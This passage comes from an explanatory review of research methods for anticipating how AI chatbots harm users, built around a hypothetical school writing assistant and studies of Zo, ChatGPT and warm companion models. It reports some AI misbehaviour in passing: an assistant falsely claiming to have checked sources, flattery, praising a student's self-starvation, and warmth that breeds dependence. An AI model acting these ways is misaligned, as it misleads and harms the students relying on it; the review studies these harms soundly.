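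The AI in these stories kept failing. A student's AI assistant cooked the wrong meals and mixed up appointments. A woman's translation glasses couldn't recognize a speaker's accent, and the speaker walked off in frustration. The characters then managed without the AI, often by relying on their own abilities or on other people. Basoah and colleagues call this "hopeful failure". In the discussion afterwards, one participant related the translation story to her own experience of people not understanding her dialect.

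The instructions had pointed towards harmony, so these results are some evidence that participants do not simply write what researchers ask for. However, the workshop began with a reminder of an earlier session, in which the same participants had talked about feeling culturally excluded by AI writing tools and about the erasure of African American English. This makes it less surprising that they raised dialect, but the concern is still real. A team that tested the writing assistant only with speakers of standard English might not have heard it.

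*AI Story Relay* (2023) also uses shared story writing, but its purpose is to get developers and prospective users talking to each other, with an AI coaching service as the test case. Participants in group work can clash or influence each other's opinions. Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019) complain that most research on design fiction workshops reports only apparently successful results, with little detail on how participants interact. They describe several kinds of mild conflict between participants across five workshops. In the Design Pal discussions, one participant first thought the user should own the design, then decided the user should also credit the AI "after hearing what everyone said". Rezwana had already collected everyone's first opinions in the survey, before the group discussion could influence them.

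### Scenario writing by a hundred people

Stories can also come from much larger groups if each person writes alone. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news within five years. People in a trial run had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves, so the researchers told each person to write about a member of their own group.

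All three groups wrote about inaccurate news and lost jobs, but only news consumers wrote about harm to mental health, and only developers wrote about a lack of regulation. With 35 to 43 stories per group, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to have students and teachers imagine their own experience rather than leave that to engineers.

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, gave a similar task to people in the United States, this time about personal chatbots and with a free choice between good and bad effects. Each participant wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters and then explained why its outcome mattered to them. The researchers sorted the 106 usable stories by the effects they described, and one story could count more than once:

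| Effects in the story | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 (44.3%) | 5 (4.7%) |
| Undesirable | 40 (37.7%) | 26 (24.5%) |

In the good futures, chatbots helped people organise their lives, learn faster or get through a difficult time. The bad ones included isolation, lost skills, cheating and unemployment. Very few writers imagined a benefit to society as a whole. Kieslich and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between what people want for themselves and what they fear for everyone. A company that only asked whether customers liked its product would have trouble noticing this conflict.

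The stories also included some rare ideas. One writer thought chatbots might lead people to abandon religion, and another thought they could be especially helpful to people with ADHD. Only six stories were about education. A team making a school product would therefore learn little from such a general prompt, and would do better to set the story in a classroom.

Participants in large online studies can also have a chatbot write their story, which may then reflect the worries about AI that a language model typically generates rather than the participant's own. The researchers asked people not to do this and disabled pasting. Even so, in the chatbot study, detection software flagged 16 stories, and 14 of their writers withdrew when the researchers contacted them. In the news study, the researchers removed 17 stories that showed at least two signs of AI writing or haste.

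Some researchers use model-written stories on purpose. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) contains a prompt for a story of about 300 words, set in 2029, about harm from generative AI in the news. Under the prompt's rules, characters cannot reflect on what has happened, so the interpretation is left to readers. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) also has the model rewrite its story as if certain laws were in force, such as a duty on publishers to help readers identify AI-generated articles. The writing team could use the same technique to produce two versions of a story, one where the assistant has a memory and one where it does not, and compare students' reactions. The team would still need the students, because a model's story cannot show what they care about.

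### How far the story suggests the answers

One objection to the Design Pal study is that its themes came from Rezwana's own story and survey. The story raised ownership, leadership, data collection, public data and personal conversation, the survey asked about each, and each became a theme. Rezwana acknowledges that the story partly shaped the themes. The reactions may also depend on details of the character. Twelve people were uneasy about a judgemental, overly personal AI, and they might have felt differently about a politer one.

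Instructions can have the same effect when participants write the story. Participants in the chatbot study were told in advance about limitations such as inaccuracy, bias and risks to privacy, so it is unsurprising that their stories included inaccuracy and privacy violations. Both of Kieslich and colleagues' studies also offered a bonus for the best tenth of stories, judged partly on creativity. This may have encouraged people to write about dramatic events rather than slow, dull harms.

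Deliberately including a provocation can still be worthwhile, because people overlook some problems unless a story points them out. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States using 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. Each scenario illustrated one of 12 failure modes, which are recurring ways in which a system, its makers or its users cause harm. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting or using data improperly.

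Readers of a story about the writing assistant would probably notice an invented quotation but not wonder whose essays the model was trained on. Participants in the Design Pal study, however, discussed copyright and training data at length, possibly because the story drew attention to those topics. Their discussion shows what people think once someone raises the subject, but not whether it would have bothered them otherwise.

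A team can reduce the influence of the story by starting with an open one. Liao and Muller recommend beginning with little more than characters and an opening to find out which values matter, then writing narrower stories about decisions where those values conflict. The team could also give some participants a plain description of the product instead of a story and compare the responses. Neither Rezwana nor Kieslich and colleagues made this comparison, so their studies cannot show how many of the concerns came up because of the fiction.

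### Films in the background

People also come to design fiction with other stories in mind. Rezwana and Maher mention *Ex Machina*, in which a robot feigns affection for a man and leaves him to die, and *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system. A reader who has seen either might expect Design Pal's friendliness to end badly. One of Basoah and colleagues' participants said she could think of few films in which technology was entirely positive, and the researchers suspect that such plots influenced the workshop stories.

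Liao and Muller see this familiarity partly as an advantage, because it gives people practice in imagining life with machines. They also think a story about a specific product can direct attention away from killer robots and towards ordinary situations. That seems right for the writing assistant, whose likely problems are undramatic. But it is hard to tell afterwards whether a participant's unease came from the product or from films. Asking participants what the story reminds them of in their own lives might help, as it did with the participant whose dialect people had not understood.

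### Finding concerns and counting opinions

The Design Pal study was also small, and one person did all the coding. Rezwana reports that 13 participants thought the user should own the result, but the figure is 12 in the shorter account of the same study. The difference is trivial, but it illustrates that coding a rambling remark requires judgement. Basoah and colleagues had several people analyse the material independently and asked participants to check the interpretations. In the news study, two researchers coded the first 30 stories separately and agreed on categories before one of them coded the rest.

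Defenders of the method can reply that it is meant to discover issues, and that measuring how common an opinion is requires a different kind of study. Kieslich and colleagues say their chatbot study can provide guidance on "where to look first". The Design Pal study, with 18 participants, is nearly useless for estimating how common an opinion is. Ten of them wanted the user in control, but even if they had been a random sample, the share of the population with that view could plausibly be anything from about a third to three-quarters.

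Discovering a concern takes far fewer people. If a share p of the population would mention it, the chance that at least one of n participants does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in ten would mention a concern, the chance that at least one of 18 participants will raise it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If only two in a hundred would mention it, the chance is about 30% with 18 participants and 88% with 106. Small studies can therefore find most common concerns, but rare concerns are more likely to come up in larger studies.

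The calculation assumes that participants resemble the people the product will affect. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their online panel excludes people with few digital skills, and the 18 Design Pal participants were 28 years old on average. Adding another hundred adults would reveal little of what worries a fifteen-year-old about an assistant her school chose. The writing team would learn more from a dozen students, some of their teachers and a few parents, and could add each concern to its harm matrix regardless of how many people raised it.

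## Interviews and surveys of what users expect

Design fiction collects reactions to a system that nobody has used. But many of the students who will get the writing assistant have already used other chatbots and will expect it to behave similarly. Interviews and surveys can reveal these expectations and the expectation gap, which is the difference between what users believe a system can or will do and what it actually does.

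### Voice assistants that told jokes

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, described this gap in voice assistants. Between November 2014 and February 2015, they interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now or Cortana. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, for instance by asking for a joke. One woman whose requests kept failing said that Siri had at least "nailed the jokes". The scripted jokes suggested a social intelligence that the assistant lacked, and people then expected the same quality when they asked for something useful.

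In most cases, users stopped expecting an assistant to work after it had failed at an important task two to six times. Many then used it only for reminders, alarms and the weather. Users of Google Now, which had less of a personality, thought of it as a voice-operated search tool and judged its abilities more accurately.

People who knew less about technology expected more at first, and they tended to blame themselves when a request failed. Those who understood the difficulty of speech recognition expected less and blamed the software.

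Luger and Sellen explain these problems using two "gulfs" described by the design theorist Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants to do and the actions a system makes available. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what state the system is in and what it has done. Half of the interviewees said they did not know what their assistant could do, and most could not tell whether it was learning from them.

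Four of the five women said the assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, and the men had this problem less consistently, yet the paper reports no meaningful differences between genders. Five women are too few to establish whether there is a difference, but a product team that heard this in its own interviews should test for one.

### Why expectations can be too high or too low

Siri's users soon learned to expect less because its failures were obvious. A chatbot's failures can be much harder to see, since a paragraph with an invented quotation may be as well written as one with a real one. The model's confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which current models were, on average, more confident than their accuracy justified.

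The chat format contributes to this. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models and found that they assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it made the confidence ratings more accurate. The writing assistant's developers could try this method before deciding which passages to flag as doubtful, although the researchers tested it on benchmark questions, not essays.

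Users who expect too much of an assistant rely on it too heavily, as when a student hands in the invented quotation. Expecting too little also causes harm. After her teacher catches the quotation, the student might ignore the assistant's correct warning that she has the wrong date for a battle. Or she might assume that it forgets each conversation, and tell it about her parents' divorce, which she would have kept private if she had known it remembers. Her consent to the data collection would then mean little, because she misunderstood what she was agreeing to.

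### Questions borrowed from research on manipulative design

For *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 people about the ethics of conversational user interfaces. Ten were frequent users, and the other 17 were researchers who study these interfaces or practitioners who develop them. The start of the method section lists nine researchers and eight practitioners, but the participant table lists eight researchers and nine practitioners.

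Five of the nine interview questions came from research on "dark patterns", which are interface designs that steer people into choices that benefit the company. An earlier study of about 11,000 shopping websites had identified five characteristics of such designs:

- They place unequal burdens on the available choices.
- They hide the effect of a choice.
- They create false beliefs.
- They obscure or delay necessary information.
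- They restrict the choices available.

The researchers reworded these for conversation. For example, they asked interviewees how the design of a conversational interface may induce false beliefs. This wording assumes that the problem exists, so the answers help identify what forms it takes but not how common it is. Other questions covered the interviewees' own experience, limitations that users overlook, and the situations and groups in which people are especially vulnerable.

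The interviews averaged about 42 minutes. Four researchers divided the transcripts and identified five themes through thematic analysis. The last column below adapts the paper's guiding questions to the writing assistant.

| Theme | An example from the interviews | Question for the design team |
|---|---|---|
| Building Trust and Guarding Privacy | A practitioner described privacy settings buried three or four menus deep | Can students easily see and delete what the memory holds? |
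| Guiding Through Interactions | A user had to test everything to find out what worked | Does the assistant explain what it can help with? |
| Human-like Harmony | A user felt as if a friend were in their pocket | Does its manner suggest feelings or abilities it lacks? |
| Inclusivity and Diversity | A user's disabled friend could not remember the commands | Does it work for students who write in a dialect or a second language? |
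| Setting Expectations | Advertisements had led a user to expect everything to run smoothly | Does it admit when it cannot do what a student asks? |

All three groups wanted systems to be more open about their abilities and their handling of data. However, frequent users complained that features were hard to find, while practitioners thought users were not taking full advantage of what the systems could do. A company that consulted only its own developers might therefore conclude that users need more training rather than clearer menus.

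Opinions about human-like systems also varied. Several researchers wanted artificial voices that people could easily tell from human ones, and some practitioners wanted the system to say that it is a machine. But one practitioner thought a virtual companion could benefit lonely people, and another thought human-like systems were not a problem because people can tell the difference.

The frequent users mostly talked about voice assistants and seemed to have little experience with chatbots. Complaints about memorising commands are therefore less relevant to current chatbots, which accept ordinary sentences. Concerns about privacy and human-likeness apply more directly.

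### The CUI Expectation Cycle

Mildner and colleagues combined the themes into a framework called the CUI Expectation Cycle (CUI stands for conversational user interface). It places the user on one side and the system on the other, with the expectation gap between them. Two "bridges", based on Norman's gulfs, cross the gap:

1. The Evaluation Bridge runs from the system to the user. The system communicates what it can do, and the user forms expectations from this.
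2. The Execution Bridge runs from the user to the system. The user turns those expectations into a goal and tries to achieve it.

Each bridge has a "delimiter" that weakens it. Deception weakens the Evaluation Bridge by giving users unrealistic expectations, and distrust weakens the Execution Bridge by making users hold back from using the system. Either can result from the design or from the user's earlier experiences. The framework also draws on a theory of customer satisfaction, in which people judge a purchase by comparing it with what they expected.

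Suppose a student asks the writing assistant to check her sources. It cannot open them, but it replies, "Your sources look great!" She concludes that it has checked them and hands in the essay, but her teacher finds that one source does not exist. The next week she ignores everything the assistant tells her about sources, including a correct warning that she has named the wrong author. The misleading reply led her to expect too much of the assistant, and then too little. The team could prevent both mistakes by having the assistant explain that it can check the format of her references but not whether the sources exist.

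The evidence for the framework is thin. Mildner and colleagues applied it to four published papers they chose themselves and found that it fitted the problems in them. This shows the framework can organise known problems, but they did not test whether designers who use it build better systems.

Closing the gap between what users expect and what a system does would not remove every ethical problem. If a student expects the assistant to praise her weak essay and it does, it has met her expectation, but the essay is still weak.

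### Ethical stances after using ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion

*Demographic Influences on Ethical Perspectives in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Rezwana, 2024) surveyed people just after they had written a story with ChatGPT and illustrated it with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants gave their views on who should own co-created work, human-like AI, data collection by AI, and the effect of co-creative AI on society.

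The abstract lists 115 participants, but the participants section lists 155 (87 men, 64 women and 4 non-binary people), and the groups in both of the paper's tables also add up to 155.

Rezwana sorted the participants with k-modes clustering, which groups people who gave similar answers and describes each group by its most common ones. This produced two ethical stances:

| Issue | "Conservative-Positive" (114 people) | "Liberal-Negative" (41 people) |
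|---|---|---|
| Who should own the work | The human | The human and the AI |
| Human-like AI | Neutral | Somewhat good |
| Data collection | Somewhat good | Neutral |
| Effect on society | Somewhat positive | Somewhat negative |

The names "conservative" and "liberal" are confusing because they do not refer to party politics here. A group made up mostly of politically liberal Hispanic women tended towards the Conservative-Positive stance. People in the smaller cluster typically wanted to share ownership with an AI even though they considered its effect on society somewhat negative, so a team cannot infer someone's views on one issue from their general enthusiasm about AI.

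The clusters differed significantly on all four issues, but this is weak evidence that the two stances are real. The clusters were formed from answers on those same issues, so they were almost certain to differ.

Rezwana also found that participants' views differed by upbringing and gender. Those who grew up in large cities tended to be positive about data collection, while those from rural areas tended to be negative. Among men, 60.9% thought only the human should own the work and 31% preferred shared ownership. Among women, the figures were 42.2% and 54.7%.

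### How weak the links are

The paper reports the strength of most of these links as Cramer's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one):

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the two characteristics were unrelated, n is the number of people, and k is the number of rows or columns in the table of counts, whichever is smaller.

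The reported values range from 0.21 to 0.24. The strongest link, at 0.24, is between gender and views on ownership, but knowing someone's gender would still be little help in guessing their view. A designer who guessed that every man and woman in the study preferred human ownership would be right about 80 of 151 people, or 53%. Guessing human ownership for the men and shared ownership for the women would be right for 88, or 58%.

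The formula also suggests which of the two reported participant counts is correct. For the link between the two stances and three demographic clusters, the reported p-value of 0.035 implies a χ² of about 6.7. With 155 people, V would be √(6.7/155) = 0.21, which matches the paper. With 115 people, it would be 0.24. The 115 in the abstract is therefore probably a typing error.

A bigger problem is the number of tests. A p-value below 0.05 means that a result at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real association. Rezwana tested each of the four ethical issues against about a dozen demographic characteristics, or roughly 48 pairs. Even if none were related, we would expect about 2.4 significant results (48 × 0.05), and the paper reports three. If the tests were independent, three or more would appear by chance about 43% of the time.

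A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold would be about 0.001, and none of the three results would meet it, since their lowest p-value is 0.022. Rezwana does not mention a correction but calls the study exploratory, and it would be reasonable to check the results in a larger study.

Demographic patterns in survey answers are a poor basis for personalising a product, though Rezwana suggests this as one possible use. If a writing assistant collected more data from students who grew up in cities, it would often be wrong about what they wanted, and it would treat students differently because of a pattern that may not exist. It could instead ask each student directly, which would take one question.

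### Failures that people mention

Surveys can also test whether people know what might go wrong. In August 2025, Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people about an imaginary chatbot, Waso. About half read only about a task for Waso, such as finding nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The rest also read about a failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe with nuts, and rated how likely it was.

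When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of responses mentioned poor output and 26.7% mentioned invented information. Few mentioned decisions that companies make earlier, such as what data to collect or how much to disclose about a model's limitations. One participant described AI as "non biased and fact based".

Li and colleagues may be right that people are often unaware of these earlier failures, but the result is clearer evidence of what comes to mind first than of what people know. Participants only had to describe something that could go wrong, so someone who wrote about a false answer might also have known about disputes over training data.

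People who did not use generative AI mentioned improper data collection more often than users did, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties". The researchers suggest that this concern may be one reason people avoid AI. If so, a company that interviews only chatbot users will underestimate how common the concern is.

The wording of the task also affected the answers. When Li and colleagues asked about AI's impact in general, participants named mostly societal or environmental harms, such as job losses. In response to the scenarios, they named more varied and personal risks, including injuries and academic penalties. They associated the nut recipe with bodily injury and a wrong answer about African countries with false beliefs, although both scenarios illustrated a failure of common sense. A team would therefore probably learn less by asking students about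 "the risks of AI" than by asking what could go wrong the night before an essay is due. Everyone who read the scenario about classmates generating essays against the rules rated it very likely.

Participants most often wanted governments (48.9%) and AI companies (46.7%) to deal with the harms, while 11.6% mentioned users. The wider public may be less alert even to visible errors, because the participants were unusually experienced. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey the researchers cite.

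### Interviews conducted by AI

Interview studies are usually small because each conversation takes up a researcher's time. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has avoided this limit by having Claude conduct the interviews (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers and Claude first prepare a plan with a common set of questions. Claude then talks to each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers, and researchers analyse the transcripts with help from AI.

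A trial with 1,250 professionals found a difference between how people say they use AI and how they use it. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them on tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks involved collaboration, and Claude did the task itself in 49%.

The company offers several explanations, including differences between the two samples and the possibility that people revise Claude's work after the chat ends. Also, one percentage is a share of people and the other is a share of tasks. Someone who sincerely thinks of AI as a collaborator might still hand it five routine emails a day.

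In the interviews, all 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Similarly, students who tell an interviewer they only want feedback may ask for a full draft when a deadline is close.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used the method on a much larger scale. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* considers this plausible and compares the study with an archive of 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide.

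Participants described what they would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, and 81% said it had already taken a step towards that vision. The other 18.9% said it had not, either because it fell short or because they were not yet using it for that purpose. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, and one Brazilian had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong.

These figures probably make users look more satisfied than they are. Everyone interviewed had a Claude account and chose to spend time talking to Claude, so people who had given up on chatbots were largely missing. The interviewer was also a version of the product, so some participants may have been polite to it, as people were to the computer in Nass's experiment. Heyselaar repeated that experiment and did not find this effect, but a chatbot that asks thoughtful questions gives people more reason to be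 polite than a desktop computer does. Anthropic could measure any such effect by randomly assigning some participants to a human interviewer.

A company that runs both the interviews and the product can compare what people say with what they do. Under Anthropic's privacy notice for interviews completed after 23 March 2026, it may combine answers with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude. It may also share interview data with outside researchers or journalists, depending on participants' choices. If the writing assistant interviewed students in this way, the team would learn more than from interviews or usage data alone, but would also hold another record of what minors had said in a chat.

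### Three reactions to a human-like partner

Rezwana and Maher's earlier studies and Rezwana's 2024 survey all examined how people feel about human-like AI partners, and the results seem to conflict.

| | Drawing experiment | Design Pal study | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38 | 18 | 155 |
| What they did | Drew with a talking and a silent program | Read and discussed a story | Used ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion |
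| What they judged | The two programs | A fictional AI | Human-like AI in general |
| Reaction | 30 found the talking version more like a partner | 12 were uneasy about its human-like manner | 38% of men and 42% of women were positive; about a third of each were neutral |

Part of the explanation is what the AI talked about. Creative PenPal kept to the drawing, while Design Pal asked about the user's private life. Rezwana and Maher report that people found Creative PenPal more "personal" when it could communicate, and they count this as a benefit. But an AI that seems attentive to someone's drawing is different from one that asks about their family.

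The 2024 survey did not resolve this. Its questions were about co-creative AI in general, and it defined human-likeness to include speech, personality and embodiment. Participants had just used a text chatbot and an image generator, neither of which has a body. When answering, some may have been thinking of ChatGPT's politeness and others of a talking robot.

The methods also encourage different kinds of judgement. Someone using a program notices whether it is pleasant and helpful at the time. Someone reading about it has time to wonder where the data goes, and a group discussion can raise worries that no individual had thought of. Using Design Pal would not show that the unease about it is mistaken, because one drawing session cannot reveal what a company will do with a recording. People who object to a description of an AI may still enjoy using it.

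The questions also differed between studies. Participants in the drawing experiment compared two versions, and could prefer the talking one while disliking human-like AI in general. The Design Pal figure covers people who expressed discomfort, mostly in open discussion. The survey offered a neutral option, which about a third of men and women chose.

The dates of the studies may also matter, since Rezwana and Maher published the drawing experiment before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 2024 fluent AI partners were ordinary products. However, in the 2024 survey, Rezwana found no association between people's familiarity with the two systems and their ethical views. This is some evidence against the idea that people simply get used to human-like AI, though a survey of 155 people could miss a modest effect.

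Expertise may explain the difference between the Design Pal study and the survey. Half of the Design Pal participants rated themselves as knowing a lot about AI, ethics or both, and such people may be quicker to see risks. The survey recruited people through an online platform and required only that they be adults. Age is an unlikely explanation, since participants averaged about 28 in both.

A team could separate some of these explanations by keeping the system and the question the same. Half of a group of students might use the writing assistant for one session while the other half read transcripts of those sessions, and everyone would then rate how comfortable they were with the assistant's manner. If the readers were more uneasy, the difference would come from reading the transcripts instead of using the assistant. The team could also have the assistant discuss only the essay with some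 students and ask others about their weekend.

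## Observing use before release: prototypes, trials and simulated conversations

Interviews and stories can reveal what people think of a system, but a team also needs to know what people will do with it. The team can watch a few people use a prototype, follow hundreds of users for several weeks, or have a language model play the user in thousands of conversations. Prototypes are cheap, and a team can use them to answer a narrow question in days. Long trials cost far more but come closest to ordinary use. Simulated conversations are easy to repeat after every product change but don't involve real users.

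### Prototypes with a hidden person

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person plays part of the system so that researchers can test a design before building it. The name comes from the story, in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a curtain.

Rezwana and Maher used the method in their 38-person drawing experiment, but only for the sketches that had to resemble the user's drawing. Participants shared their screens so that the hidden person could see what they were drawing. Rezwana and Maher wrote all the cartoon pencil's lines in advance, from its greeting to its closing congratulations. They also told participants to include at least three of the AI's suggestions.

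The team behind the writing assistant could test a memory feature this way before building it. A colleague would read a student's earlier messages and pick a detail for the assistant to bring up, such as her parents' divorce when she needs a topic for a personal essay. The team would see whether she takes the suggestion, changes the subject or closes the window. A dozen sessions might be enough for the team to decide that the assistant should never raise family matters first.

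A scripted prototype is a poor substitute for a system that can converse freely, though. Users of Creative PenPal could answer the pencil only by clicking buttons, so the experiment could not show what happens when people argue with it, tell it about a bad day or ask it to do the whole design. The pencil's lines were also the same for everyone, whereas a language model's replies depend on what the user has said and may become more flattering or more personal as the conversation goes on.

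Letting the hidden person type freely would solve only part of this problem. People type slowly, and they have judgement that a model may lack. If a student writes that she has stopped eating, a model might praise her self-control. A colleague playing the model would not, so the study could miss the failure that matters most. The student may also confide in what she believes is a machine while a stranger reads every word. The team would have to tell her afterwards and let her withdraw what she wrote.

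A team can now build a rough assistant on an existing model very quickly, so it makes sense to use the model to generate replies and have a hidden person simulate only the features that do not exist yet.

### What people brought to Zo

Conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Zo are an early example of what people do when they can type anything. Zo ran on messaging services such as Facebook Messenger and Kik from late 2016 to early 2019, and over a million people talked to it. It had the persona of a 21-year-old woman. It searched more than 80 million pairs of remarks and replies from public forums for a suitable answer, rather than generating one with a large language model, and gave prewritten replies to some common or sensitive messages.

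*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes a study of the complete chat logs of 2,000 users. Judges read each log and decided what mainly motivated the user. The categories are rough, because the first three judges agreed on only 20% of users and further judges settled most of the rest.

Some of Zo's features did not work as the designers expected. The team released a new game or other "skill" every week to bring people back, but people who came mainly for the skills had an average of 3.3 sessions, compared with 12.2 for those looking for friendship. The skills may have attracted people who were less interested to begin with, so these figures do not show that skills drove people away. Zo politely deflected sexual messages, but some users worked the refusals into their role play, treating Zo as a character who was cold at first but would warm to them.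 Abusive users usually became angrier when Zo stopped responding to them for a while.

Zo's poor memory often made it contradict itself. This pleased people who were arguing with it, because they thought they had changed its mind, but people who had confided in it could react very badly.

Users asked Zo about drugs, body image, mental health and domestic violence. Some returned day after day for reassurance, and others followed its advice and came back to report what had happened. Many of those who discussed their feelings seemed young and isolated, although Brinkman and Grudin did not know their ages. The team wrote replies for subjects such as depression and suicidal thoughts and mixed them into the open conversation.

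Zo also offered a helpline link to people who expressed suicidal intentions. Internet trolls pretended to be in distress to send emergency services out on false calls, and Microsoft had to withdraw the offer. A prototype session with a cooperative volunteer would not have revealed this. The writing assistant's team could look for similar problems by asking a few testers to misuse each safeguard on purpose.

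### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Attachment and dependence develop too slowly to show in a single session. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for 28 days, asking them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

They assigned each participant at random to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They discussed whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology. Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

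- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- time spent socialising with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, including distress at being separated from it
- problematic use, from 1 to 5, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm

At the end of the four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes. Fang and colleagues suggest holidays or the season as possible causes.

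The comparisons between groups are more informative. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. These differences were small, and the largest was 0.11 points of dependence, between the engaging voice and text. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but less dependence. The advantages of voice faded among people who used the chatbot longer each day, particularly with the neutral voice.

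The voice affected how long people talked. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If the voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing them at equal amounts of use hides some of that harm.

Typed conversations also contained more emotional content and self-disclosure than spoken ones, possibly because people can type without being overheard. The makers of a text-based writing assistant therefore shouldn't assume that leaving out a voice will stop students from confiding in it.

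Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the instructions required, so the trial is mainly evidence about light use. One person averaged nearly 28 minutes. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a small number of participants used ChatGPT far more than required and were more likely to report lower emotional well-being than at the start. The paper warns that effects on such a small group can disappear in an average across all users.

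Rare harms might not appear in a trial at all. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, the chance that it affects none of 981 participants is 0.999⁹⁸¹, or about 37%. In a product with a million users, the same harm would affect about a thousand people.

### Later trials

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth more precisely. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity to increase its relationship-seeking behavior, or subtracted the pattern to reduce it. This produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Over four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal or political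 topics, and whether the model could use earlier conversations.

Participants initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. They never rated the warm versions significantly more helpful overall. People who used the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. Their emotional and social health did not measurably improve.

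The researchers also measured behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they liked the AI less over time but missed it more. However, about a quarter of people would fit this pattern by chance if each feeling were equally likely to rise or fall. The difference between groups is better evidence. The warm versions produced roughly one more case for every 23 people than the cold ones did.

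Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. This is mildly reassuring about the writing assistant, but the trial tested memory for only a month and did not examine what a school or company might do with the stored conversations.

Trials of other products have had different results. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games, and Replika had no overall effect on their social health. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students given Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, were in a better mood after six weeks than students without it. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those with the app. Some of this benefit may come from students knowing they had received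 help.

The choice of comparison also matters, because a chatbot can be better than nothing and still be worse than the human contact it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

### Assigned use and the use people choose

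In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. This result most resembles the worry about heavy use, but it is correlational, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic while participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely, but loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but this would not account for someone who turned to ChatGPT after a relationship ended in the second week.

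*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. It has the same limitation, because the participants chose how to use their companions.

Assigning people to heavy use would not fully solve the problem. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour because a researcher pays them may respond differently from someone who cannot stop. Assigning heavy use would also be unethical if the researchers expected it to cause harm.

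Another approach is to take the chatbot away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. That group also saw more people in person, and was still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the break ended.

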